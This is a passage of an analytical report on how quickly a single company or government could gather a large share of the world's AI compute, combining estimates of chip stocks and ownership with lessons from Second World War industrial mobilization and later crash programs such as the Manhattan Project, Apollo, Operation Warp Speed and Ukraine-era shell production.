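# How fast one actor could mobilize a large share of the world's AI compute in a race

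## What is AI compute, and who holds it today?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. A few American cloud companies own most of it. They use it to develop their own models and to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and they rent chips to outside customers, including some of the best-known AI developers. A company or government could try to combine much of this capacity for a single AI effort. A mobilization is a deliberate, rapid shift of existing and new resources to one overriding purpose.

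Speed matters most in a race between rivals. If one side could gather a large part of the world's chips within weeks, competitors and regulators would have little time to respond. If it took years, ordinary commercial growth might produce as much compute first. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes open data on the chips, data centers and money behind AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 without any mobilization. The question is how much a mobilization would add to a buildout of that size.

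### Chips, data centers and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the leading kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. AI data centers hold thousands of these chips. Here, a data center can be one building or several, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, with the same owner or operator. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts. SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX, owns Colossus 2.

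The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Since chips differ so much in speed, a bare count of them means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak speed:

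H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP per second)

At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips. Each has a peak speed of 1,299 teraFLOP per second, which is 0.66 of an H100's 1,979, so the campus comes to about 460,000 H100e. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 470,000; the chip count is a round number.) Newer chips can be faster than an H100, and one of Google's TPUv7 chips is worth about 2.3 H100s. A developer with a million H100e could carry out at once dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

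Peak speed is a theoretical figure that overstates some chips' performance more than others'. When a finished model writes an answer, the limit is often how quickly the chip can fetch data from its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under American export limits, with slow arithmetic and ample memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s. Those come to only about 224,000 H100e, yet an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6×. H100e is therefore a decent guide to who can train models but a rougher guide to who can run them.

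### What the chips are doing

Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, over weeks, until it performs well. Developers also run many smaller experiments before and alongside any big training run to learn which designs and data work. The compute used for training and experiments is called R&D compute. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and it brings in the revenue.

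OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, R&D took the larger share, most of it for experiments and the rest for final training runs. A developer with an even split could at most double its R&D compute without adding chips, even if it cut off every customer and gave all its chips to research.

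### The world's stock and its growth

The stock of compute is everything installed at a given moment, and the flow is what is added over a given period. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, though some of those chips were not yet running. If the typical chip goes into service one quarter after its sale, about 16 million H100e were running by then. If the lag is two quarters, about 12 million were. The evidence on the lag is mixed. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But Nvidia and other sellers may book a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, well before any data center has them, which would make the lag longer.

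The sales estimates come mostly from financial reports. Nvidia, whose chips supply about two thirds of the world's AI compute, publishes its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models and divides by estimated prices. It then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. Other makers disclose less, and the estimates for Amazon's Trainium are the least reliable. In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The count leaves out smaller chipmakers. It also includes retired chips, but this probably matters little because so much of the stock is new.

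Growth continued in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after a sixfold jump in 2023. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That equals a tenth of all the AI compute the world had bought by the end of 2025.

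These rates allow a rough estimate of the current stock. A tripling to 20 million means buyers bought about 13 million H100e in 2025. If they bought two and a half times as much in 2026, cumulative sales would reach a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) used a longer-run growth rate of 3.4× a year for total capacity, which would give nearly 70 million. The lower number fits the more recent data better. With either number, more than half of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, so an actor with no chips today but first claim on a year's output would end that year with most of the world's supply.

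### Who owns it and who uses it

The hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, own most AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was far ahead of the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that was in Google's own TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million H100e.

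The split among owners is less certain than the total. Nvidia tells investors that four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates for each customer's purchases, then checks whether the results are plausible given each company's capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also explains that these companies don't own all of their data centers outright, because outside investors own part of some and others serve as collateral for loans.

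Who uses AI compute differs considerably from who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models), own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier developers inside Google and Meta, have parent companies with large amounts of compute but must share it with other divisions. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 roughly half of Meta's went to the systems that rank posts and advertisements.

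The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column shows each median as a share of the two estimates of operating compute, 16 million and 12 million H100e.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11–15% |
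| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4–5% |
| Sum of the medians | 6,127,000 | | 38–51% |

So half or more of the world's AI compute was probably used for work other than frontier AI, such as ranking content, running smaller companies' models, generating images, and research in biology and robotics. A mobilization would draw on this compute.

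Some rows of the table are more reliable than others. OpenAI's is the most reliable because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates which Nvidia chips that capacity probably powers, and gets roughly 900 H100e per megawatt, or 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. A separate calculation divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their close agreement is good evidence for the estimate.

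Anthropic's row relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's compute at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill, about 42% of OpenAI's, suggests a smaller figure, although cheaper chips or a late surge in spending could explain the difference. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside knows how each parent company divides its chips. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

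The intervals come from Monte Carlo models, which draw each uncertain input many times from a range of plausible values. Each interval covers the middle 90% of the results. The input ranges rest partly on the researchers' judgment, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges.

Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that capacity or leaving it out changes a developer's compute total by 10 to 25%. This choice matters for mobilization because a developer may earn money from those chips but have no power to move them to research.

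The ranking has probably changed since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated that Anthropic's spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone and was growing faster than OpenAI's.

### The American and Chinese shares

China's share of the world's compute is about 5%, 10% or 14%, depending on whether one counts ownership, location or access. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting the chips they bought openly from Nvidia, its American competitor AMD and the Chinese maker Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users could access about 2.8 million H100e,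 with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central figure is 14% of the 20 million sold.

Smuggling and renting explain most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ChinaTalk estimate includes about another million H100e rented abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia, but its author calls this part "the mother of all uncertainties". A companion article that worked backward from the needs of Chinese AI models reached nearly the same total, which slightly supports the estimate, but ChinaTalk still claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. In a crisis, the rented compute would be the easiest part for a foreign government to cut off.

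The 72% figure probably understates US control, because American companies also own data centers abroad. ChinaTalk assumes that Americans have some access to nearly everything outside the Chinese total, which would put the upper limit at around 86%. In early 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported a similar split from a separate dataset, attributing about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it covered to the United States and 15% to China.

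These shares count compute located in a country or owned by its companies, and neither government directs its national share. Companies held about 80% of AI supercomputer performance by 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Governments, universities and everyone else held the rest. The US government could potentially claim a larger share than any other actor in the world, but it controls only a small share until it takes steps to do so.

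### What a large share would take

An actor's compute share is the fraction of the world's operating AI compute that it can direct. In a mobilization, only the chips used for that effort count. This section uses 25% and 50% as markers for a "large" share. An actor with 25% would have about twice the largest developer's share at the end of 2025, and one with 50% would have as much compute as the rest of the world. At that date, 25% was 3 to 4 million H100e, roughly what OpenAI and Google DeepMind had combined, and 50% was 6 to 8 million, as much as all five developers in the table combined and possibly more. If 50 million H100e have been sold by the end of 2026 and installation takes a quarter, the same shares will then require about 10 and 20 million. An actor that added no chips during that year would lose more than half its share.

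No single site holds a large share of the world's AI compute. Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, has about 3%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites together held 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, so anyone who wanted half would have to run about a hundred data centers.

An actor can raise the share of the world's compute working on one effort in three ways. The quickest on paper is conversion, which means reassigning chips the actor already has. Google is the extreme case. It owns a quarter of the world's compute and its frontier developer uses perhaps a tenth, although it rents out a good part of the difference under contract. The second way is consolidation, which means gaining control of other people's chips by renting them, buying them or the company that holds them, or using the force of law. This already happens commercially. In the spring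 of 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100e that its competitor xAI had built for itself. The third way is to capture new output by getting ahead of other buyers for the chips that factories are about to deliver. Because the world's stock of compute more than doubles every year, this may matter more than the other two.

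Four delays decide how long any of this takes:

- The decision lag runs from the first call to mobilize until someone has both the authority and the will to do it.
- The transfer lag runs from that decision until the actor can direct the compute.
- The integration lag runs from gaining control of the compute until it does useful work on the new effort. Software written for Nvidia chips, for instance, needs adapting before it runs well on TPUs.
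- The build lag runs from ordering new compute until it is running.

They do not all apply to every route:

Time to mobilize existing chips = decision lag + transfer lag + integration lag

Time to mobilize new chips = decision lag + build lag + integration lag

Both sums somewhat overstate the delay, because stages can overlap. Engineers can adapt their software while lawyers negotiate a contract. For a company that converts its own idle or internal chips, the transfer lag is close to zero, and most of the wait comes from the decision and the engineering. An actor that takes over another buyer's place in the queue for chips already on order skips much of the build lag, but must first persuade or compel that buyer to give up the place.

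## How fast did economies convert to war production in the Second World War?

The United States had almost no arms industry in 1938, but its factories later made about two thirds of the weapons the Allies used in the Second World War. Few other shifts of a large economy to a single purpose have left such detailed records. The records make it possible to separate how long American leaders took to decide from how long the physical work took.

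The American car industry, the country's largest, took about six months to switch to war production. The government ordered an end to civilian car production in January 1942, and by July nearly all of the industry was on defense work. But that order came 20 months after the German attack on France, which had started large-scale American rearmament. Weapons output then kept rising until late 1943, because much of what the military needed could not come from car plants.

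### The 18-month plan

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and its industry was still tooling up when the fighting ended 19 months later, so American troops fought largely with French and British weapons. Because of this experience, the War Department wrote a series of industrial mobilization plans between the wars. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports that its officers surveyed 25,000 private factories and picked about 10,000 for war work. The plans began on "mobilization day", when one powerful agency would take charge of the economy. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025) recounts that for most of the 1930s the planners allowed 18 months for mobilization.

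Mobilization day never came. President Franklin Roosevelt rejected the last version of the plan in 1939 because he did not want to give one agency so much power and most voters wanted to stay out of the war. The effort instead grew in steps, which *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020) groups into three phases. In the first, from the mid-1930s to the spring of 1940, the navy expanded and France and Britain ordered American aircraft. The second began with the German attack in May 1940. Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, and in June the Army adopted a $6 billion program to equip 1.2 million soldiers and build factories that could equip 4 million. The third, full mobilization, followed the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

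Whether 18 months was a bad forecast depends on the starting date. Eighteen months from June 1940 was December 1941, when output was still small. American factories built 4,052 tanks in 1941, against 29,497 in 1943. Most kinds of munitions peaked in late 1943 or 1944, at least three and a half years after the program began. The peak came about two years after Pearl Harbor, which looks much closer to the plan, but counting from then leaves out 18 months of factory building, without which the peak would surely have come later. Cancian and colleagues conclude that American forces did not have all their equipment until late 1943 or early 1944.

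Between 1941 and 1943, yearly output of combat aircraft rose sixfold, tanks sevenfold, naval ships nearly eightfold and artillery ninefold. Output therefore grew 2.5- to 3-fold a year, only slightly faster than yearly additions of AI compute, which have recently grown 2.5-fold a year without any mobilization. Workers also got quicker with practice. A Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took 105 days to build in July 1942, just over 50 in 1943 and 40 by the end of the war.

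### Agencies without authority

For the first year and a half, no one in Washington had both the power and the will to make companies take war work. Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission in May 1940, and it was the main agency that year. Business executives on salaries of a dollar a year ran most of it. They could coordinate volunteers but not compel anyone. The Army and Navy kept control of their own contracts and were slow to say what they would need, so the commission could not work out how much steel or aluminum to set aside.

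In January 1941 Roosevelt replaced the commission with the Office of Production Management, run by William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a labor leader. The office formally had full power to plan the mobilization, but it waited eight months for authority to allocate materials to private industry. It also quarreled with a second agency that oversaw prices and civilian supply.

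A lack of legal authority was only part of the problem. In mid-1940 Congress gave the president the power to put defense orders ahead of civilian ones. Roosevelt passed that power to the commission in October, but the commission never used it to impose mandatory controls on private firms. Civilian manufacturers faced no binding limits until about a year after the law passed.

Another weakness of the early priority system was that nobody kept the total of high-priority orders within what the country could produce. A rating set which orders a supplier should fill first, so a high rating was worth less as more orders received one. K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, recalled that the value of his company's priorities for machine tools "quickly melted away like snow on a hot day".

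After Pearl Harbor, Congress gave Roosevelt broad wartime powers, and in January 1942 he created the War Production Board, which could restrict civilian production across the economy. The board still needed more than a year to find a workable way to allocate materials. It first asked manufacturers to report their needs every quarter, but this proved too cumbersome. In 1943 it switched to the Controlled Materials Plan, under which it used the national supply of each key material to set a fixed quantity for each armed service, and each service divided its share among its manufacturers. This kept allotments in line with supply.

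The earlier confusion caused problems well into the war. In November 1942 manufacturers were late with more than 10,000 tanks because they lacked steel tracks. The services also asked for far too much. They requested $110 billion for 1943, and it took several rounds of cuts to reach about $80 billion, which the board thought possible. Another history, also titled *Industrial Mobilization*, says that setting up the full set of agencies took nearly four years, from August 1939 to May 1943, and argues that output could have been higher even at its peak.

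### From cars to weapons

In 1940 the US car industry employed more than 500,000 people and sold 3.7 million cars. It knew more about mass production than any other industry in the country, and its large engineering departments could adapt military designs for factories to make in quantity. It also used large amounts of materials the military needed, including 18% of the nation's steel in 1939.

The carmakers had good reasons to hold back. Sales were recovering from the Great Depression, and the tools and factories for making tanks would be of little use after the war. In 1940 only 8% of the industry's workforce was on defense work.

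Knudsen began by negotiating with the companies. On April 17, 1941, he asked them to cut car production by 20% for six months, starting in August. They largely agreed, partly because he measured the cut against the record output of the previous 12 months, so it would barely reduce sales. Under the final plan, the three biggest companies cut production by 21.5%, medium-sized ones by 15% and small ones not at all. Knudsen's office feared that a deeper cut would put people out of work before there were enough defense jobs for them.

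The agency for civilian supply thought this far too weak and announced a 50% cut without consulting Knudsen. After a long argument, they agreed on a mandatory cut of 43% for the year from August 1941 to July 1942. (One of the official histories gives 50%, but the other accounts that Wanek cites agree on 43%.) Meanwhile the carmakers, expecting limits, tried to build more cars, and the steel industry hurried to supply them, which made the national shortage worse for a time.

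At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board ordered companies to stop making passenger cars once they had finished that month's quotas. Defense work in the auto industry grew by 46% over the next two months. By July, 95.1% of the industry was working on defense.

That last figure overstates how complete the conversion was because it is a share, which rises when the government bans civilian production even if weapons production doesn't grow. Across the economy, weapons production grew only modestly in the first half of 1942 and rose sharply toward the end of the year. The carmakers seem to have changed over in about six months but needed longer to reach full output.

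Many defense plants were built during the 20 months before the ban. Chrysler signed a contract for a tank factory in August 1940, construction of the Detroit Tank Arsenal began in September, and the plant was complete by April 1941. If Roosevelt had banned civilian car production in May 1940, many assembly lines would probably have stood idle, because the weapons designs and the tools to make the weapons did not exist yet. A ban in the spring or summer of 1941 is easier to defend, because by then the government had contracts to place and the carmakers were using up scarce steel.

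### What the car plants could not make

Early estimates of how much of the car industry's plant capacity could be converted ran from 15% to 50%, with the carmakers' own figures at the low end. The carmakers argued that tanks and aircraft needed huge, reinforced buildings with a completely different layout. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later told a Senate committee that the companies had supplied inaccurate data. The committee noted that the carmakers became more optimistic about converting their plants only when they could no longer make cars in them. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the companies misled the government on purpose. But they knew the plants best and had a financial reason to give a low number, and officials had no good way to check it.

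The government therefore paid for new factories, which in October 1941 were due to handle 62% of the carmakers' defense work. Converted factories were due to handle the other 38%. The companies were still using most of their old floor space for cars, so this split doesn't show how much they could technically have converted.

Converted plants did best with products close to what they already made, such as trucks, jeeps and parts for larger weapons. Car manufacturers also produced almost 90% of the bombs American aircraft dropped. Complete tanks were harder for converted plants to build. Two new government-owned plants, one operated by Chrysler in Detroit and the other by General Motors' Fisher Body division, built 35,371 of the 88,410 tanks the United States produced during the war.

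The United States had hardly any explosives or shell plants to convert. In July 1940 it could make only 12 tons of TNT a day, less than a tenth of what a single plant later produced. The Army's Ordnance Department spent about $3 billion on more than 60 new munitions factories. It owned them and hired private companies to run them, so the companies didn't risk being left with useless plants after the war. Most of these companies had never made munitions. Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble, for example, ran plants that loaded explosives into bombs and shells. The average shell-loading plant took nine months to build, while every British ordnance plant had taken at least a year.

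The early start mattered a great deal. By the time the United States entered the war, builders had finished 57% of the War Department's new plant construction. They completed the main phase in the summer of 1942, and munitions output surged in the months that followed. According to the Army's history, which Hacker cites, production capacity did not rise until one to two years after Congress had paid for it.

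Building new factories also took money and materials away from immediate production. Germany and Japan hoped for quick victories, so they concentrated on getting more from their existing factories. This raised output sooner but limited how much it could grow. The United States could build first because its factories were out of enemy range and its allies were already doing much of the fighting. An actor in a close AI race might not be able to build first.

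#### Machine tools

A new factory could not start production without machine tools, the lathes, presses and drills that cut and shape metal parts. Most came from about 200 small companies with fewer than 100 employees on average. Many of these companies were reluctant to expand because they expected the orders to stop and leave them bankrupt. When every industry placed orders at once, delivery times rose to between 6 and 12 months.

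The Detroit Tank Arsenal needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures before it could start on its first model. Ford had to design 8,128 new tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 tools for its engine plant in Chicago and still had only three quarters of them in late 1943.

Poor scheduling added to the delay. Officials usually placed the contract for a weapon first and the contracts for its tools later, so many factories ordered tools only when they already needed them. If a building takes nine months to construct and its tools take nine months to arrive, waiting until the building is finished to order the tools lengthens the project from nine months to 18. Some companies also hoarded tools they weren't using.

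The government eased the shortage by ordering tools before anyone had asked for them. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that paid for factories and equipment, placed $235 million of orders in May 1941 and raised them to a peak of $1.36 billion in 1942. It kept the tools in a common pool and assigned them to factories as needed.

#### Changing designs

Weapons also changed while factories were learning to make them. Chrysler had barely started producing the M3 tank when the Army declared it obsolete and replaced it with the M4 Sherman. The B-24 bomber went through 372 changes to its initial design, which took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Ford responded by building aircraft in blocks. It kept making a set number of the old version while it prepared the line for the new one, so production continued, although some aircraft were out of date when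 they left the factory.

An entirely new aircraft took about two years to go from design to production in quantity. France began ordering $300 million worth of American planes and engines in 1938 and had received only a third of them when Germany attacked in 1940.

Preparation before the war shortened some of these delays. From 1938 Congress paid for "educational orders", small contracts that let a company learn to make a weapon. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that one order brought full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year. Army officials thought their prewar studies of how to make particular items had saved at least three months. But the Army placed only two educational orders for tanks, and neither did much good.

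### How much did the war speed up production?

The dates show how long each step took, but not how much faster production grew than it would have otherwise. One way to estimate this is to compare growth before and after a shock, as Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière (2026) do in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. They collected past cases to learn how quickly robot makers could respond to a sudden jump in demand.

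Their measure is the annual multiplier, the factor by which production grows in a year. Over several years one can calculate an average:

Annual multiplier = (output in the last year ÷ output in the first year)^(1 ÷ number of years between them)

American factories built 331 tanks in 1940 and 29,497 in 1943. That is an 89-fold increase over three years, or an average of about 4.47-fold a year (the cube root of 89), which is the figure for US tanks in the table. The table's last column divides the multiplier after the shock by the multiplier before it.

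| Product and shock | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.70 |
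| Small video-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This effect compounds each year. If American tank production had continued to grow 2.57-fold a year, it would have reached 17 times its 1940 level by 1943. It actually reached 89 times that level, about five times what the earlier trend would have given, because the annual growth factor was 1.74 times as high.

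Two of the six cases fall outside the range, the drones slightly below it and synthetic rubber far above it. The United States had relied on natural rubber from Southeast Asia, and after Japan conquered the region, the government paid for a new industry to replace it. Production started near zero, so the first few plants could multiply output many times over. Even so, the industry took four years to build with ample government money. There is a good case for leaving rubber out when the question is about a product that factories already make in large numbers. That is a judgment, though, and including all six cases would widen the range to 1.2 to 4.65.

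The figure for American tanks has a milder form of the same problem. The Army had built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, so the industry was tiny when the war began. Production rose 12-fold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and by less than a fifth in 1943, so no single year was close to the average of 4.47. Growth slowed in 1943 largely because the Army had decided it needed fewer tanks. The country's 16 tank plants could by then have made 7,705 a month, but production peaked at about 4,000, so a multiplier of this kind reflects demand as well as capacity.

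### The Soviet evacuation

Within two days of Germany's invasion on June 22, 1941, the Soviet government had set up a council to move factories out of the German army's path. According to official Soviet figures, it moved about 1,500 industrial plants between July and November, most of them by rail to the Volga region, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Soviet planners had far more authority over industry than Washington did. The state owned the plants, so it did not have to negotiate over profits or compensation, as Washington did with the carmakers.

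The move was still slow and disruptive. Official figures put industrial output in November 1941 at less than half its June level, although the loss of territory to the German army explains part of the fall. According to the same figures, the eastern regions alone matched the whole country's prewar arms output by March 1942, about nine months after the invasion. These figures deserve some caution because the Soviet government had good reason to present the evacuation as a triumph.

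The comparison with Detroit is rough, since many of the evacuated plants already made weapons and only had to restart elsewhere. Soviet tank production grew more slowly than American production, at 1.91-fold a year compared with 4.47-fold, but the Soviet Union already had a large tank industry when the war began. The clearest difference is how long each government took to decide, which was days in Moscow and 20 months in Washington. Both countries then needed months to get their factories working again.

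## What do later crash programs and emergencies add?

A mobilization of AI compute would be narrower than the conversion of 1942, which involved a whole economy. One technical effort would take what it needed while the rest of the economy carried on. The closest match from the Second World War is the Manhattan Project. Later examples are the Apollo program, the rush for ventilators and vaccines in 2020, and the expansion of arms production for the war in Ukraine.

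The times in the table run from the date of decision.

| Case | Decision | Time to first output | Time to peak | Resources taken | Powers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | January 1942 | 42 months (first bomb test) | 2–3 years (spending) | 0.4% of US GDP in the peak year | Top priority rating, secret budget |
| Apollo | May 1961 | 98 months (first landing) | 5 years (spending) | 0.4% of US GDP in the peak year, or about 0.8% for all of NASA | Ordinary budget, top priority rating |
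| Ventilators from General Motors | March 2020 | 3 weeks | Within 5 months | One $489 million order, one car-parts plant | Compulsory order |
| Covid-19 vaccines (Operation Warp Speed) | May 2020 | 7 months (first authorized vaccine) | 11 months (US deliveries) | About 0.1% of US GDP | Advance purchases, priority ratings |
| US 155 mm artillery shells | March 2022 | Already in production | Not reached after 4 years | Under 0.01% of US GDP a year | Emergency contracting rules |
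| Ukrainian drones | December 2023 | Already in production | Still rising in July 2026 | No reliable figure | State orders |

### Atomic bombs and moon rockets

Scientists began warning in 1939 that Germany might be building an atomic bomb, but Roosevelt didn't give tentative approval for an American one until January 1942, and final approval came that December. Based on the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the decision took more than two years and the work another three and a half.

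In 1942 nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the Army built plants to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plants to produce plutonium at Hanford, Washington, at the same time. This was expensive, but a failure at one site would not have stopped the project. The first estimate was $148 million through 1944, but the project ended up costing $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. In February 1944 congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funds for a project they knew almost nothing about.

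*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) points out that the Manhattan Project could also claim AAA, the highest wartime priority rating. AAA kept its value better than the ordinary ratings, partly because the project was small next to the war economy, taking 1% of federal spending at its peak. Its demands on some individual resources were heavier. Copper was scarce, so the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind magnets at Oak Ridge, which was using about 1% of the nation's electricity by 1945. An effort to obtain half of the world's AI chips would be different, because large existing users would have to go without them.

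Apollo also had the money and a top priority rating, but it still took eight years. Most of that time went into designing and testing machines that did not exist when the program began. President John Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before Apollo 11 reached the Moon. The Saturn V rocket was the largest single cost, at $6.4 billion of the program's $19.4 billion.

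Berg and Ho convert the two peaks into mid-2025 dollars. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP becomes about $122 billion a year, and 0.8%, their figure for NASA under Apollo, becomes $244 billion. The larger sum was roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's AI hardware. A government that matched Apollo's share of the economy would therefore contribute mainly by putting the chips under one direction, since it would not spend much more than the market does.

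### Ventilators and vaccines

On March 27, 2020, President Donald Trump ordered officials to make General Motors build ventilators under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first. The company had already spent a week preparing with Ventec, a small ventilator maker. It shipped the first machines in mid-April and finished the order of 30,000 by the end of August.

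Nearly everything favored speed. Ventec had a working design, the pandemic had shut the car plants, and the government had promised to buy every machine. The order was also small for a car company. Many of the ventilators went into a stockpile because hospitals needed fewer than officials had feared.

Vaccines were harder, since in early 2020 nobody had an approved one to copy. Operation Warp Speed, the American program that began in May, paid companies to prepare factories and make doses before trials had shown which vaccines worked. Production and testing could then run at the same time, but some of the money would have been wasted if a vaccine had failed. Regulators authorized the first vaccine in December, seven months into the program. But the designs were older than the program. Moderna had chosen its design in January, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, drawing on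 years of research into related viruses.

Mass production took longer than making the first doses. The program aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, the two companies with authorized vaccines had released about 64 million, around a fifth of the goal, and deliveries in the United States did not peak until the spring. The government had legal tools available, and by Berg and Ho's count, officials invoked the Defense Production Act more than 100 times during the pandemic.

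### Shells and drones for Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army set out to raise its output of 155 mm shells, its standard artillery round, from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported 40,000 a month in June 2025, when the Army still expected to reach its goal only a few months late. Output was 36,000 a month in March 2026, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026).

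American shell output thus grew 2.6-fold in four years, about as much as yearly additions of AI compute have recently grown in one. The annual multiplier for shells was 1.27, well below the 1.7 that Denain and Rivière give for American and European shells together. European output may have grown faster, but American output alone would have grown roughly 1.7-fold a year if the United States had met its goal.

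The Army had money for 155 mm shells, spending $4.5 billion on production between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver 2026), but it was short of the shells' steel bodies, which separate factories must forge before others can fill them with explosives. The inspector general called these parts "the limiting factor" (Army Times 2026). The filling plants are on course for 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027, while three of the four factories for steel bodies can together supply only 71,000.

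The fourth was to be a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, run by the arms company General Dynamics. The company offered a Turkish production line instead of copying its old factory in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The line was already available, so it looked faster than ordering traditional machines piece by piece. Its maker had designed it for an older shell made from a different steel. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company and the government, reports that the Army ordered three of these lines without first seeing the equipment make the newer shell. Congress had suspended the usual rules on competitive bidding to save time.

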